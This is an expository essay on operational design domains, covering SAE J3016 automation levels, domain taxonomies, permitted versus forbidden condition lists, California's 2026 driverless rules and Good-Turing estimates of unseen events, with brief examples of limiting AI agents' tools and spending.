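# Operational design domains and environment restriction as limits on the novelty AI systems meet

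## What an operational design domain is

An operational design domain is the set of conditions for which engineers design an automated system. For a car, these are places, weather, light, traffic and speed. For software, they can be tasks, tools and users. The term comes from driving automation, where manufacturers use it to state where and when a car can drive itself. Developers set similar limits for AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment system.

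Suppose a company runs driverless taxis in a warm, dry city with wide streets, and the cars have a good record there over several million miles. In another city an hour away, the same cars are not allowed to carry passengers. The authority there has issued no permit, and the company may not want one yet, because the second city has snow, trams and steep, narrow streets. The company has never tested the cars in those conditions, so it can vouch for them only in the first city. Waymo and other operators have opened their services city by city for similar reasons.

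Part of the difficulty is statistical, because a system's measured performance depends on the mix of cases it is tested on. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86%. With the proportions Wiesbrock gives for Germany, about three dogs to four cats, the figure is 90.7%. A taxi's safety record depends on the mix of its streets in the same way, so a system that copes better with cars than with cyclists will do worse in a city with more cyclists. Reweighting the old record could correct for that, but not for things in the second city that the company's engineers have never met.

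### The SAE definition and where it came from

The definition in general use comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard better known as J3016. SAE International is an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial vehicle industries. J3016 defines an operational design domain as the operating conditions in which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions include, but are not limited to, restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road.

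The committee's examples include a vehicle that works only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour, and a lorry that collects parts from a sea port by day and takes them along a fixed route to a distribution centre 30 miles away. ASAM, an association that writes standards for vehicle testing, compares a low-speed shuttle, which shares its set urban routes with pedestrians and cyclists, to a motorway system that works only on a divided four-lane road in the dry.

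A feature has a single domain, which may combine many conditions, and it works as designed only while all of them hold. A geofence, which is a map boundary that the system is not permitted to cross, is therefore only one part of a domain. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) equivalent of J3016, gives the example of a driverless vehicle that picks up customers inside its geofenced area. If that vehicle's domain also excludes thick fog, the vehicle can leave its domain while standing still, because fog can form around it.

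The idea of an operational design domain predates the term. In 2013 the German Federal Highway Research Institute published a report on the legal consequences of vehicle automation, which sorted systems into levels. SAE International largely adopted those levels in the first edition of J3016, published in January 2014, and added one for full automation. That edition used the phrase "driving modes" for the conditions a system could handle. Technology and Society notes that the document tripled in length over revisions in 2016 and 2018, and that "operational design domain" replaced the earlier wording. The new term still addressed the conditions under which a system can operate. SAE International now advises against "driving mode" because it is imprecise and leaves out many of the conditions that matter.

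J3016 is voluntary and imposes no requirements. The manufacturer decides a feature's domain and level of automation, and according to SAE International no set of tests could conclusively settle the level. A domain in this sense states what the designers intended. *Defining the operating environment*, Hawkins's guidance for the car industry from the University of York, goes further and defines the limits as those within which the vehicle can be shown to drive itself safely. These limits may come from the sensors, such as a camera that works poorly in bright, low sunlight, or from the vehicle itself, which needs longer to stop on ice. The maker then has to show that the vehicle is safe inside the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and reaches a safe state when that happens.

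### The levels of automation

J3016 has six levels, from 0 to 5, based on how the system and a person divide the work. Up to level 2, a person drives or supervises all the time. From level 3 up, the system does all of the driving while it is switched on.

At level 3 a person need not watch the road but must be ready to take over on request. Under ISO's wording, the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after making the request. At level 4 the car must drive inside its domain without relying on a person to take over. When it is about to leave the domain, or when something breaks, it must stop safely, for instance by pulling on to the hard shoulder, switching on its hazard lights and calling for assistance. Fallback is the engineering term for the response when a system can no longer continue as designed, whether a person or the car carries it out. The driverless taxi of the opening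 example is a level 4 system.

Level 5 has no domain limit. ISO's *Road Vehicles*, a standard on how to specify a domain, treats a level 5 domain as unlimited, with operation possible everywhere. SAE International's definition is slightly narrower, requiring the car to manage any roads and conditions that a typically skilled human driver could reasonably manage in its region of the world. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Taxonomic Odyssey* that level 5 does not mean anywhere on earth. Like a human driver, a level 5 car would pull over and wait in a white-out snowstorm or on a flooded road.

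Kim and colleagues also found that people still use the levels as a ranking, although SAE International insists they are not one. Airport shuttles illustrate why this is misleading. They have run without drivers for decades and count as level 4, but they follow a fixed course, physical barriers keep everyone else out, and they are mostly sheltered from the weather. A level 3 car that drives in mixed traffic on open roads, in rain and snow, is technically much harder to build, even though its number is lower and a person has to stand by. The shuttles can use simple machinery because their designers made the surroundings simple.

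Kim and colleagues cite critics who complain that J3016 covers environments and infrastructure in too little detail. SAE International partly concedes the point, explaining that its committee described domains in less detail than the roles of the system and its user because so many domains are possible. Other bodies have since drawn up long lists of road types, weather and other conditions that a manufacturer can combine to define a domain.

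An operational design domain is in principle a technical limit, whereas a permit is a legal one. SAE International gives the example of a car that can drive on every road in the United States but stays out of Canada and Mexico for legal or business reasons. The car still counts as level 5. In a footnote, however, the committee grants that manufacturers may also consider revenue and risk management when they set a domain. A map of a taxi service therefore doesn't show whether the cars would fail outside its boundary, whether nobody has checked, or whether the company sees too few customers there. The reason for the boundary affects how much confidence it deserves and what evidence is needed before anyone moves it.

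### Novelty, edge cases and the long tail

For an operational design domain, a situation is novel if it is of a kind for which nobody trained, tested or instructed the system. *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024) shows a photograph of street art on a building that YOLO v5, a widely used object detector, labelled as a bus. It also describes the March 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which a test car with an automated driving system killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle. The system repeatedly changed its classification of the pedestrian, lost the information about the person's path and failed to warn the distracted safety driver. Few human drivers would find a person pushing a bicycle remarkable, but novelty depends on what the system has learned, so a scene that looks ordinary to its designers can still be unfamiliar to it.

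An edge case is a single rare situation. In an example from J3016, a driverless car stops because an object in its lane appears too large to drive over. A remote assistant, a person elsewhere who answers queries from the car or suggests a path, sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to go on.

The long tail is the collection of such cases, each rare but together common. Besides the bag, J3016's examples include unannounced roadworks, emergency crews sending traffic off the motorway after a crash, and a police officer telling drivers over a loudspeaker to ignore a stop sign. As an invented example, if there were a thousand kinds of odd situation and each came up once in a million miles, a car would meet one about every thousand miles. A fleet driving 100,000 miles a day would meet about a hundred daily.

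Many of these cases occur well inside the domain. In SAE International's example, the car meets the unannounced roadworks within its domain, and a remote assistant has to give it a new path around them. Hawkins also relays a recommendation that a domain description should cover things that are rare but in scope, such as toll booths and police traffic stops. A boundary therefore reduces the number of unfamiliar situations but doesn't eliminate them, and the size of the reduction has to be measured.

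Alignment is the degree to which a system acts as the people it serves would want, including in situations nobody foresaw. The term is used mostly for AI agents. For example, a company might ask an agent to free up space on a server, and the agent might find a large unlabelled folder. Deleting the folder would fulfil the request literally, but a well-aligned agent would consider that it might be the only copy of something and ask before touching it. The agent needs no rule about unlabelled folders to do this, provided it has a sound idea of what its employer cares about.

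### Limiting exposure and improving judgement

The makers of a system can keep it safe by preventing unfamiliar situations or by giving it the judgement to handle them. The airport shuttle relies almost entirely on prevention. A licensed human driver relies mostly on judgement, since the law lets them drive in a city they have never seen, at night and in the rain.

Most real systems both limit exposure and rely on judgement. The taxi company limits exposure by keeping its cars out of the snowy city, and relies on judgement when a car meets a bag in the road. If a remote assistant helps, that judgement comes from a person. The company using the server agent could limit exposure by giving it access to a single folder of temporary files, so it would never encounter the unlabelled folder. Or it could give the agent access to the whole server and depend on its alignment.

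Limiting exposure has the practical advantage that the people responsible can always restrict a system further without first repairing its judgement. Hawkins recommends considering further restrictions where a maker cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within the defined conditions. This option is valuable for machine-learned systems because, as Wiesbrock points out, they always retain some shortcomings, and engineers cannot fix a single wrong classification the way they would fix an ordinary software bug. However, restrictions also make a system less useful. For example, a taxi that will not go to the airport loses the passengers who want to go there, and an agent limited to one folder cannot tidy the rest of the server.

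Ryan and McDermid raise a more basic doubt. People describe a domain in terms such as fog, rain or road layout, while a neural network works on arrays of numbers, so the conditions that cause trouble for people may not be the ones that cause trouble for the network. In their view, a tighter written domain and more testing of edge cases would at best prevent a few more failures, and could give engineers false confidence. They would rather probe the trained network to find out where it works, then add safeguards for where it doesn't. Their short position paper has two illustrations and no measurements, and they say they are unsure how feasible the probing is. The doubt applies less to the airport shuttle, whose barriers keep out nearly everything, including things nobody anticipated. It applies fully to a city street, where the operator can choose the street but not what appears on it. An agent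 that reads email is in much the same position, because anyone with its address can send it something new.

An agent with doubtful alignment might be safe enough for a narrow job if it never met a situation that called for good judgement, because any poor judgement would then do no harm. Whether restriction can replace alignment in this way depends on how much novelty the boundary removes, whether the system stays inside it, and what the system does at the edge. Even if restriction works for a small deployment, it may not last as the deployment grows. An airport shuttle can keep the same track for decades. But a taxi company earns more with every district it adds, and an agent becomes more useful with each tool its owner connects, so in both cases the people who set the limits also have reasons to loosen them.

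## How the boundary of a domain is written down

The engineers who test a system against its limits, the officials who approve it and the owners who may later want to loosen those limits all need to work from the same description. J3016 leaves the wording to the manufacturer, so two companies could both write "city streets in fair weather" and mean different things. Standards bodies publish taxonomies, or lists of conditions, to prevent this.

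### Taxonomies for driverless cars

*A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios* (Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka, 2018) sets out an early taxonomy, written for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. It has six headings. Physical infrastructure covers types of road, their surfaces and their edges. Operational constraints include speed limits and traffic density. Objects include signs, other road users and things lying in the road. Connectivity covers the car's links to other vehicles, roadside equipment and remote staff. Environmental conditions include weather and light, and zones include school areas and geofences. Each heading divides into finer items, and an engineer can work down the list and note which ones the car can handle.

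The British Standards Institution's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020) reduced the headings to three. Scenery is everything that does not move, environmental conditions are the weather and the atmosphere, and dynamic elements are whatever moves, including the automated vehicle itself. Scenery has six branches: zones, drivable area, junctions, special structures, fixed road structures and temporary road structures. Under drivable area, a manufacturer states the type of road, from motorways to spaces that vehicles share with pedestrians, and then its geometry, lanes, signs, edges and surface. The geometry includes the radius of curves and whether the road climbs or falls. One kind of zone covers places where dense foliage or tall buildings interfere with the positioning signal.

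ISO drew on BSI's list for an international standard published in 2023, which kept the three headings. BSI withdrew its taxonomy in March 2025, and its *Operational design domain. Implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023* (2025) now gives guidance on applying the ISO standard. In the draft on which national standards bodies voted, ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), environmental conditions include temperature, wind, rain, snow, particulates (fine matter in the air, such as dust and smoke), light and the data connection. The draft also separates the operational design domain from the target operational domain, meaning the conditions the vehicle will meet where its operator intends to use it. An operator who compares the two can see in advance which of those conditions the vehicle was not designed for.

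People can write a domain at different levels of detail. BSI gives the example of a city council that sets out a domain when it invites bids for a driverless transport service. A manufacturer writes its own to describe what its vehicle can do. Anyone who uses a broad term must comply with everything beneath it in the taxonomy, so a manufacturer that writes only "junctions" has promised that its vehicle can cope with roundabouts.

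Limits can also depend on other conditions. In another of BSI's examples, a vehicle may drive at up to 70 miles per hour when it is dry but only 40 when it rains. Such dependencies are one reason a plain checklist may not be enough. The MUSICC project, a British catalogue of test scenarios for automated vehicles, let users describe a domain as a search query that would return the scenarios inside it. The project found that this simple form would not support all the likely uses, as Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2020) explains.

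### Permitted lists and forbidden lists

Once the headings are settled, a manufacturer can write down what it permits or what it forbids. The published ISO format allows both, as well as conditional statements like the one about speed in the rain. It also calls for objective boundaries, so a manufacturer should write "rain up to 4 mm an hour" rather than "light rain".

When a domain is defined by a list of permitted conditions, any unlisted condition lies outside it, and the system has to stop or hand over control. A list of forbidden conditions leaves unlisted conditions inside the domain, so the system carries on.

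The table below is an invented sample of a permitted list for a driverless taxi, or robotaxi.

| Heading | What the company permits |
|---|---|
| Scenery: area | Streets inside a mapped area of 40 square miles |
| Scenery: roads | Local and main roads with a speed limit of 40 mph or less |
| Scenery: junctions | Crossroads and T-junctions, with or without traffic lights |
| Environment: rain | Up to 4 mm an hour; above 2 mm, a top speed of 25 mph |
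| Environment: wind | Up to 15 metres per second |
| Environment: light | Daylight, and night where the street lamps work |
| Dynamic elements: traffic | Cars, lorries, buses, motorcycles, cyclists, pedestrians |
| Dynamic elements: the taxi | Up to 40 mph |

Suppose a warehouse catches fire and smoke drifts across several streets inside the area. The roads, rain, wind, light and traffic all match the table, but the table has no entry for matter in the air. ISO's taxonomy has a heading for this, particulates, so an engineer who checks the sample against the taxonomy will notice that the company left it empty. On a list of what is permitted, an empty heading means the company has approved nothing under it, so the smoke is outside the domain and the taxi should not drive through it.

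Suppose the company had written a forbidden list instead: no snow, no fog, no rain above 4 mm an hour, no motorways and no roads with a limit above 40 mph. That list does not include smoke, so the taxi would keep driving in smoke, although nobody at the company had decided that it should.

Both lists will contain mistakes, but the company finds out about them in different ways. If the permitted list is too short, taxis refuse to drive in conditions they could have managed, such as a little harmless dust. Passengers complain, and an engineer can test the condition and add it. If the forbidden list is too short, the company may only learn of the omission from a collision. This is a good reason to prefer the permitted list where failures can injure people, even though more journeys are lost.

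A permitted list admits more than it seems to. In practice, its default of excluding whatever is unlisted applies only within the headings it has, because every street has some feature, such as the colour of its front doors, that no list mentions. Suppose that the taxi listens for sirens, but neither the taxonomy nor the company's list has a heading for background noise. A loud street concert would then be inside the domain under either kind of list. Broad entries also admit unfamiliar things. The sample permits pedestrians, which would include a performer on stilts at the same concert under BSI's principle that a broad term covers everything beneath it. A taxonomy is therefore mainly useful for supplying headings that a single company might have forgotten, though it cannot supply one that the whole committee forgot.

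### What California requires

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. Under the final text, the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a manufacturer applying for a deployment permit must identify the domain its vehicles are designed for and certify that they are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside it.

The manufacturer then has to identify common or restricted conditions, including bad weather, types of road and geofences, in which the vehicles cannot drive themselves or cannot do so reliably, or state how a vehicle will safely leave autonomous mode if it meets conditions outside its domain. A California application can therefore list both permitted and forbidden conditions. These clauses set no format or taxonomy, so the clarity of the boundary depends heavily on how much detail the manufacturer gives. If an application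 did not mention smoke, the DMV would have to work out from the rest of the wording whether smoke was inside the domain.

The written domain determines what the manufacturer has to test. For an ordinary car, the manufacturer must complete at least 50,000 autonomous miles on public roads "throughout the intended operational design domain" before applying. For heavy lorries, the minimum is 500,000 miles with a driver on board and another 500,000 without one, part of which may be driven in other states. The manufacturer must also give local authorities a copy of the domain, with a list of every public road the vehicles will use and the days and times of operation.

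Widening the domain takes a fresh application. California DMV requires one before a manufacturer:

- extends the service to a new geographic area or type of road;
- raises the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour above the figure on the permit;
- removes a restricted condition, such as a ban on driving in heavy rain;
- changes the days or hours of operation;
- adds another vehicle model or moves to a different SAE level.

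The manufacturer cannot deploy the change until the DMV approves it. It also has to update its safety case, the structured argument that the vehicle is safe, and drive at least 25,000 more test miles, or 250,000 for a heavy lorry.

Under the speed rule on this list, an increase from 35 to 50 miles per hour does not by itself require a new application. The earlier version in the California Code of Regulations had the same margin of 15 miles per hour but did not tie it to the speed on the permit. A manufacturer could arguably have raised the speed in several small steps, which the 2026 wording prevents.

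The DMV can also shrink a domain over a problem that does not justify suspending the permit. It may restrict the area, road types, weather or hours in which the vehicles operate, and lift the restriction once the manufacturer has shown that it has dealt with the cause. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), local emergency officials can now declare a temporary area that driverless vehicles must leave or avoid, which in effect adds an entry to the forbidden list while an incident lasts.

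In California, a robotaxi company needs the DMV's approval and must also meet separate requirements set by the California Public Utilities Commission. The new rules do not change those requirements, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Two authorities can thus limit the same service for different reasons.

### Ranges and frequencies

The sample robotaxi domain gives ranges, such as rain up to 4 mm an hour, but not how often each value occurs. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) goes further in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024. Ryan and McDermid count the paper among the standards that are converging on a rigorously defined domain. It distinguishes the operating conditions of the whole system from those of the machine-learning component inside it. For the component, an applicant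 should describe both the range of each parameter and how its values are distributed across that range. The concept paper is guidance, but in November 2025 EASA began consulting on a formal proposal on the trustworthiness of AI, a step towards turning that guidance into rules.

Wiesbrock proposed in September 2026 to write the entire domain as a probability distribution. The proposal starts with an ontology, a taxonomy that also records how its items relate to each other. An ontology can express a logical rule, such as that a tunnel has no rainfall, but not a tendency, such as that summer is usually warmer than winter. Wiesbrock therefore attaches a probability to each kind of situation in the ontology and calls the result a probabilistically extended ontology.

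The difficulty is the number of probabilities. The standard tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each condition has a table of probabilities for every combination of the conditions it depends on. If the state of the road depends on five other conditions with four possible values each, its table needs 4⁵ = 1,024 rows, and someone has to revise the table whenever a value changes. In Wiesbrock's method, the engineer supplies only the overall frequency of each condition and a formula for how the conditions influence each other, and an algorithm computes the full network.

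An invented example shows why the second ingredient matters. Suppose that winter makes up 25% of the year and that snow falls on 5% of days. If a program draws season and snow independently, three quarters of its snowy test scenes (0.75 × 0.05 = 3.75% of all scenes) will be set outside winter. The engineer wants a joint distribution that keeps both overall frequencies but puts the snow in the right season. Mathematicians call this a coupling. If all the snow falls in winter, one winter day in five is snowy and both overall frequencies stay the same.

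Once engineers have such a model, they can draw test cases in the proportions in which the system will meet them and calculate how many they need. If every test passes, 299 random draws are enough to show with 95% confidence that the system is right at least 99% of the time, because a less accurate system would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. Wiesbrock also uses the model to reweight old test results and check whether the training data are balanced, and demonstrates the modelling on obstacle detection for automatic trains.

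The proposal captures changes that an ordinary list misses. When a taxi company moves to a city with more cyclists, its list of permitted conditions stays the same while the probabilities change. But a representative sample will contain very few of the rare cases that cause serious accidents, so engineers have to test those separately. The distribution, like the list, also leaves out any condition nobody included. If smoke is missing from the ontology, the model gives it no probability and the program never draws a smoky test scene.

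### Domains for general AI systems

Software that writes text or carries out office tasks has no roads or weather, so its domain needs other headings. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), written for the security company Trail of Bits, adapts the NHTSA approach to such software. Khlaaf argues that a general model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its safety in all of them. Aviation authorities approve a particular design against particular requirements rather than certifying "vehicles" in general, and Khlaaf wants assessors to examine an AI system in the same way, for each intended application.

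The taxonomy has five categories:

- **Application or domain** is the field of use, such as health, finance, law or journalism.
- **Users and agents** are the people involved, including those who use the system, those whose data it processes and those who label its training data.
- **Vector** is the part of the system through which harm can arise, such as the data, the model, the source code or the interface.
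- **Protected characteristics** include age, disability, race and religion.
- **Assets** are what the organisation could lose, from computing power and data to money.

An assessor chooses an application, goes through the combinations of the other categories and writes down the hazards. One of Khlaaf's entries concerns a program that recognises skin cancer from images. The hazard is that the training data represent some groups of people poorly, and the trigger is the use of the program on a patient who is not white. The entry lists health as the application, the end user as the person, the training data as the vector and race as the characteristic. The program may miss a cancer or classify it as benign. The assessor then grades the hazard by severity and likelihood. Khlaaf's template grades this one 2B, meaning critical and probable. Developers reduce the risk and grade it again until no unacceptable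 risk remains. Khlaaf acknowledges that estimating the likelihoods is an unsolved problem.

These categories work well as a checklist for hazards but only partly as a boundary. An application or a user can be inside or outside a domain, but protected characteristics and assets mostly identify who or what might be harmed, and a company can't keep its system safe by declaring a race or an asset out of scope. For an AI agent, a boundary also has to cover what the agent may do. The following invented sample is for an agent that pays a small manufacturer's invoices.

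| Heading | What the company permits |
|---|---|
| Tools | Read the accounts mailbox; create payments at one bank; send messages to the finance officer |
| Data | Invoices and supplier records |
| Counterparties | 140 approved suppliers, each at the bank account already on file |
| Amounts | Up to £2,000 per invoice and £10,000 per day |
| Duration | Weekdays from 9 to 5; permission ends after 90 days |
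| Anything else | Stop and ask the finance officer |

If a supplier's invoice arrives with a new bank account number, a common form of fraud, the agent is not allowed to pay it, because the list ties each supplier to the account on file. If the company had listed only the suppliers' names, the payment would have been inside the domain. But if the same supplier mistakenly resends an invoice that the company paid last month, the agent is allowed to pay it again, because the supplier, account, amount and time all match the table. Accounting software would often catch the duplicate, but this domain has no heading for duplicates, just as the robotaxi's domain had none for noise.

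The table limits what the agent can do much more tightly than what it can encounter, since any invoice may contain a strange request or a hidden instruction. But limiting its actions caps the damage. If the limits held and the agent misjudged everything for the full 90 days, it could pay out about £640,000 (£10,000 on each of some 64 working days), all to known suppliers at known accounts. The finance officer can judge whether that is acceptable for the company without knowing how the model reasons. A driverless car's domain does not cap the damage in this way, since even a slow taxi on a permitted street can kill someone.

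The last line of the table puts a person in charge of whatever the list leaves out. Khlaaf's taxonomy divides the "human in the loop" into nine roles, following a classification by three legal scholars. A person may be there to correct errors, take responsibility, slow the process down or merely be present, a role called "warm body". An officer who approves forty queries an hour without opening the invoices may be closer to a warm body than to a check on errors. A written domain should therefore state what the person has to examine before approving a payment.

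### Human categories and the trained model

All these descriptions use categories that people find natural, but Ryan and McDermid object that a trained neural network may not share them. They contrast such a network with ordinary machinery, where a simple sensor can show, for example, when the temperature has left the range a component was built for, and a human operator understands the surroundings in broadly the same way as the designers did. Neither is true of an autonomous system that contains a trained network.

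Their remedy still starts from the written domain, which engineers use to design and train the network before probing it. The probing should reveal gaps between the written domain and the conditions in which the network actually works. For each gap, they first consider whether another part of the system can cover it. They would retrain the network only if the gap was dangerous and nothing else could deal with it, because retraining can move the network's real boundary and force them to repeat the safety work. They also use the refined description to decide what to monitor while the system is running, and would have to decide how many brief departures from it to tolerate.

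Ryan and McDermid see a substantial challenge in translating the inputs on which a network fails into conditions that people can name, and the feasibility of their proposal probably depends on it. A researcher may find a region of inputs on which an image classifier fails, but that region consists of patterns of numbers. Before a safety engineer can use it, someone has to recognise a feature that the failures share, such as murals on the sides of buildings, and there may be no such feature. Engineers can already measure a network's error rate in rain or at night, but only for conditions they have thought to name, and Ryan and McDermid want to escape that limitation. Their proposal for a general method of finding the other conditions is still a research programme.

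The objection weakens some lines of a written domain more than others. A bank can check whether a payment exceeds £2,000 without involving the agent's model, and a taxi's computer can compare its position with a map and the time with a clock. The meaning of those limits does not depend on what the network has learned. The objection is stronger for a line such as "invoices for goods that the company ordered" or "no roadworks" if only the trained model can tell whether the condition holds. The model may then fail to recognise the roadworks for the same reason that it would drive badly through them. The writer of a domain can reduce this problem by stating as many limits as possible in terms that something other than the model can check.

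## How much novelty a boundary removes

Even a carefully written domain lets in situations that its writers never considered, such as the street concert that no heading covered. To judge whether a boundary is tight enough, engineers have to estimate how often events that nobody has yet seen will occur. In the 1950s, statisticians worked out how to make this kind of estimate for animal species, and the same method applies to taxi trips and to the tasks of an AI agent.

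### Known and unknown hazards

The car industry addresses this problem with ISO 21448, a standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It covers harm that a vehicle can cause even though no part has broken, for example because its software misreads a scene. The standard sorts driving scenarios into four groups, by whether engineers know of them and whether they make the vehicle behave hazardously (*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, 2023).

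For the sample robotaxi, a bus at a stop is known and harmless, provided the taxi passes it properly. If tests have shown that the taxi brakes too late on wet leaves, wet leaves are known and hazardous. A street concert that nobody at the company has thought of is unknown, and whether it is hazardous depends on how the taxi would react. The standard's goal is to have as few unknown, hazardous scenarios as possible.

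Engineers can deal with known hazards one at a time. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists the standard's remedies, which include better components and functional restrictions. A manufacturer could improve the taxi's braking or restrict it from driving on wet leaves. For unknown hazards, the standard calls for evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, and recommends exploring real roads and running long fleet tests. Betschinske and colleagues find no wide agreement on how much testing is enough.

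Unlike the other remedies, a restriction can remove hazards nobody has identified. An engineer can improve braking on wet leaves only after learning of the problem, but a company that stays out of a snowy city avoids that city's hazards without having to list them.

*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) cautions that the size of each of the four groups represents the number of scenarios, not the risk. A thousand unknown scenarios that each occur once a century may matter less than one that occurs every week, so engineers need to know how probable scenarios are as well as how many there are.

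### Estimating the unseen share

The unseen share is the probability that the next situation is of a kind not met before. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, gave a simple way to estimate it. If a naturalist has caught N animals, the chance that the next one belongs to a new species is approximately the number of species caught exactly once, divided by N. Good credited the formula to Alan Turing, and statisticians call it the Good-Turing estimate. For a fleet, it reads:

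unseen share ≈ kinds of event seen exactly once ÷ total observations

To derive it, suppose that trips are independent and that each has a fixed probability pⱼ of producing an event of kind j. The chance that kind j stays away for n trips and then turns up on the next one is pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ⁿ. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected unseen share after n trips:

u = Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ⁿ

Kind j could make its single appearance on any of n + 1 trips, so the probability that it appears exactly once is (n + 1)pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ⁿ. The expected number of kinds that appear exactly once is therefore (n + 1)u, and dividing by n + 1 gives u. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2014) state this identity in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*. It holds for any probabilities, so engineers can estimate u without knowing them. The result is an estimate because they have n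 trips instead of n + 1 and an observed count instead of an expected one.

Informally, if you remove a random trip from the record, you will find another like it unless that trip was the only one of its kind.

Suppose a fleet completes 1,000,000 trips and its engineers log 2,000 kinds of odd event, 1,000 of which occurred only once. Ordinary trips count as one more, very common kind. Dividing the 1,000 kinds seen once by the 1,000,000 trips gives a 0.1% chance that the next trip brings a new kind of event. At 10,000 trips a day, the fleet should meet about ten new kinds daily.

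Good warned that the method is less reliable when the naturalist has caught few species only once. With 1,000 such species, chance alone would usually shift the estimate by less than a tenth, but with five, the estimate could easily be wrong by half.

Independence is a stronger assumption. Ben-Hamou and colleagues concede that it may seem unrealistic even for the words in a sentence, since each word depends on those before it. Observations from different taxis can also depend on each other. If a burst water main floods a street, thirty taxis may meet the flood in one afternoon. The flood then no longer counts as an event seen once, although it happened only once, and the estimate comes out too low. Engineers can reduce this error by counting all the encounters with the flood as one observation.

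They also have to decide what counts as one kind of event. If every object in the road belongs to one kind, few kinds will appear only once, but if a mattress, a ladder and a kayak are three kinds, many will. The estimate therefore depends on the grouping as well as on the road. A sensible rule is to group two events only if a system that handles one correctly would also handle the other correctly, but Ryan and McDermid's doubt applies here too, because a trained network may not group events as its engineers do.

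### The long tail

The Good-Turing estimate describes the current record. How quickly the unseen share falls as the record grows depends on how many rare kinds there are. Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety engineer, illustrated this with a calculation for a NASA workshop in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018). He supposed that a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and that its maker tests it for a billion miles. The test will produce about 1,000 surprises, whether there are few kinds or many.

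If there are only 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles, a billion-mile test will reveal each kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers can fix them all. But if there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, the same test will reveal only about 1% of them. Fixing all of those would lengthen the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to only 1.01 million.

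The two cases produce the same total number of surprises but differ in how many are the only one of their kind. With 100 kinds, almost none of the 1,000 surprises would be, but with 100,000 kinds, about 990 would. A company that logs its surprises by kind can therefore get some idea of which case it is in.

Koopman assumed that all the kinds are equally rare, whereas in a real record some are much rarer than others. A common model for this is a power law, in which the number of kinds seen grows as a power of the number of trips:

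kinds seen = c × (trips)ᵃ, with a between 0 and 1

For distributions of this type, Ben-Hamou and colleagues show that dividing the number of kinds seen once by the number of all kinds seen gives an estimate of the exponent a. In the invented fleet, this is 1,000 ÷ 2,000 = 0.5, so the number of kinds grows as the square root of the number of trips. After another 500,000 trips, the engineers should have seen 2,000 × √1.5, or about 2,450 kinds, about 450 of them new. A constant unseen share of 0.1% would have given 500 new kinds, but the share falls a little as the record grows.

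With an exponent of 0.5, the unseen share is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trips. A record a hundred times larger, 100 million trips, would contain 20,000 kinds, 10,000 of them seen only once. The unseen share would be 0.01%, a tenth of its earlier value.

A larger fleet, however, meets more new kinds per day. The small fleet, running 10,000 trips a day, builds its record of a million trips in 100 days and then meets about ten new kinds a day. A fleet a hundred times larger runs a million trips a day and builds a record of 100 million in the same time. Its unseen share is then 0.01%, so it meets about 100 new kinds a day. A passenger in the larger fleet is a tenth as likely to meet a new kind on a given trip, but the company, its remote staff and the city have ten times as many to deal with each day.

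These results depend heavily on the exponent. With a = 0.2, the hundredfold larger record would cut the unseen share about fortyfold, and the larger fleet would meet only two and a half times as many new kinds a day. With a = 0.8, the unseen share would fall only about two and a half times, and the fleet would meet about forty times as many new kinds a day. A power law that fits the first million trips may also fail to fit the next hundred million, so any long extrapolation is a guess. Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution", another name for the long tail, on the slide introducing the idea.

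*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that if the tail of rare events is long, repeatedly driving, failing and fixing may never make the vehicle acceptably safe. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) makes the same point about ISO 21448, that finding enough of the unknown hazards may cost too much even when all the evidence on known hazards is good.

### What a geofence leaves in

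Suppose the fleet gathered its million trips all over a region, and its engineers are now considering a geofence. Of the ten new kinds of event that the fleet meets on a typical day, they judge that six depend on place, such as an unusual junction or a tram turning across the road, and that four could have happened anywhere. If the fence excludes 90% of the events that depend on place, it removes 5.4 of the ten and leaves 4.6, so the unseen share drops from 0.1% to 0.046%.

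Even a perfect fence would leave four events a day. The company could spend years refining its map and remove at most another 0.6, so it would do better to work on the other four, for instance with limits on weather or hours of operation.

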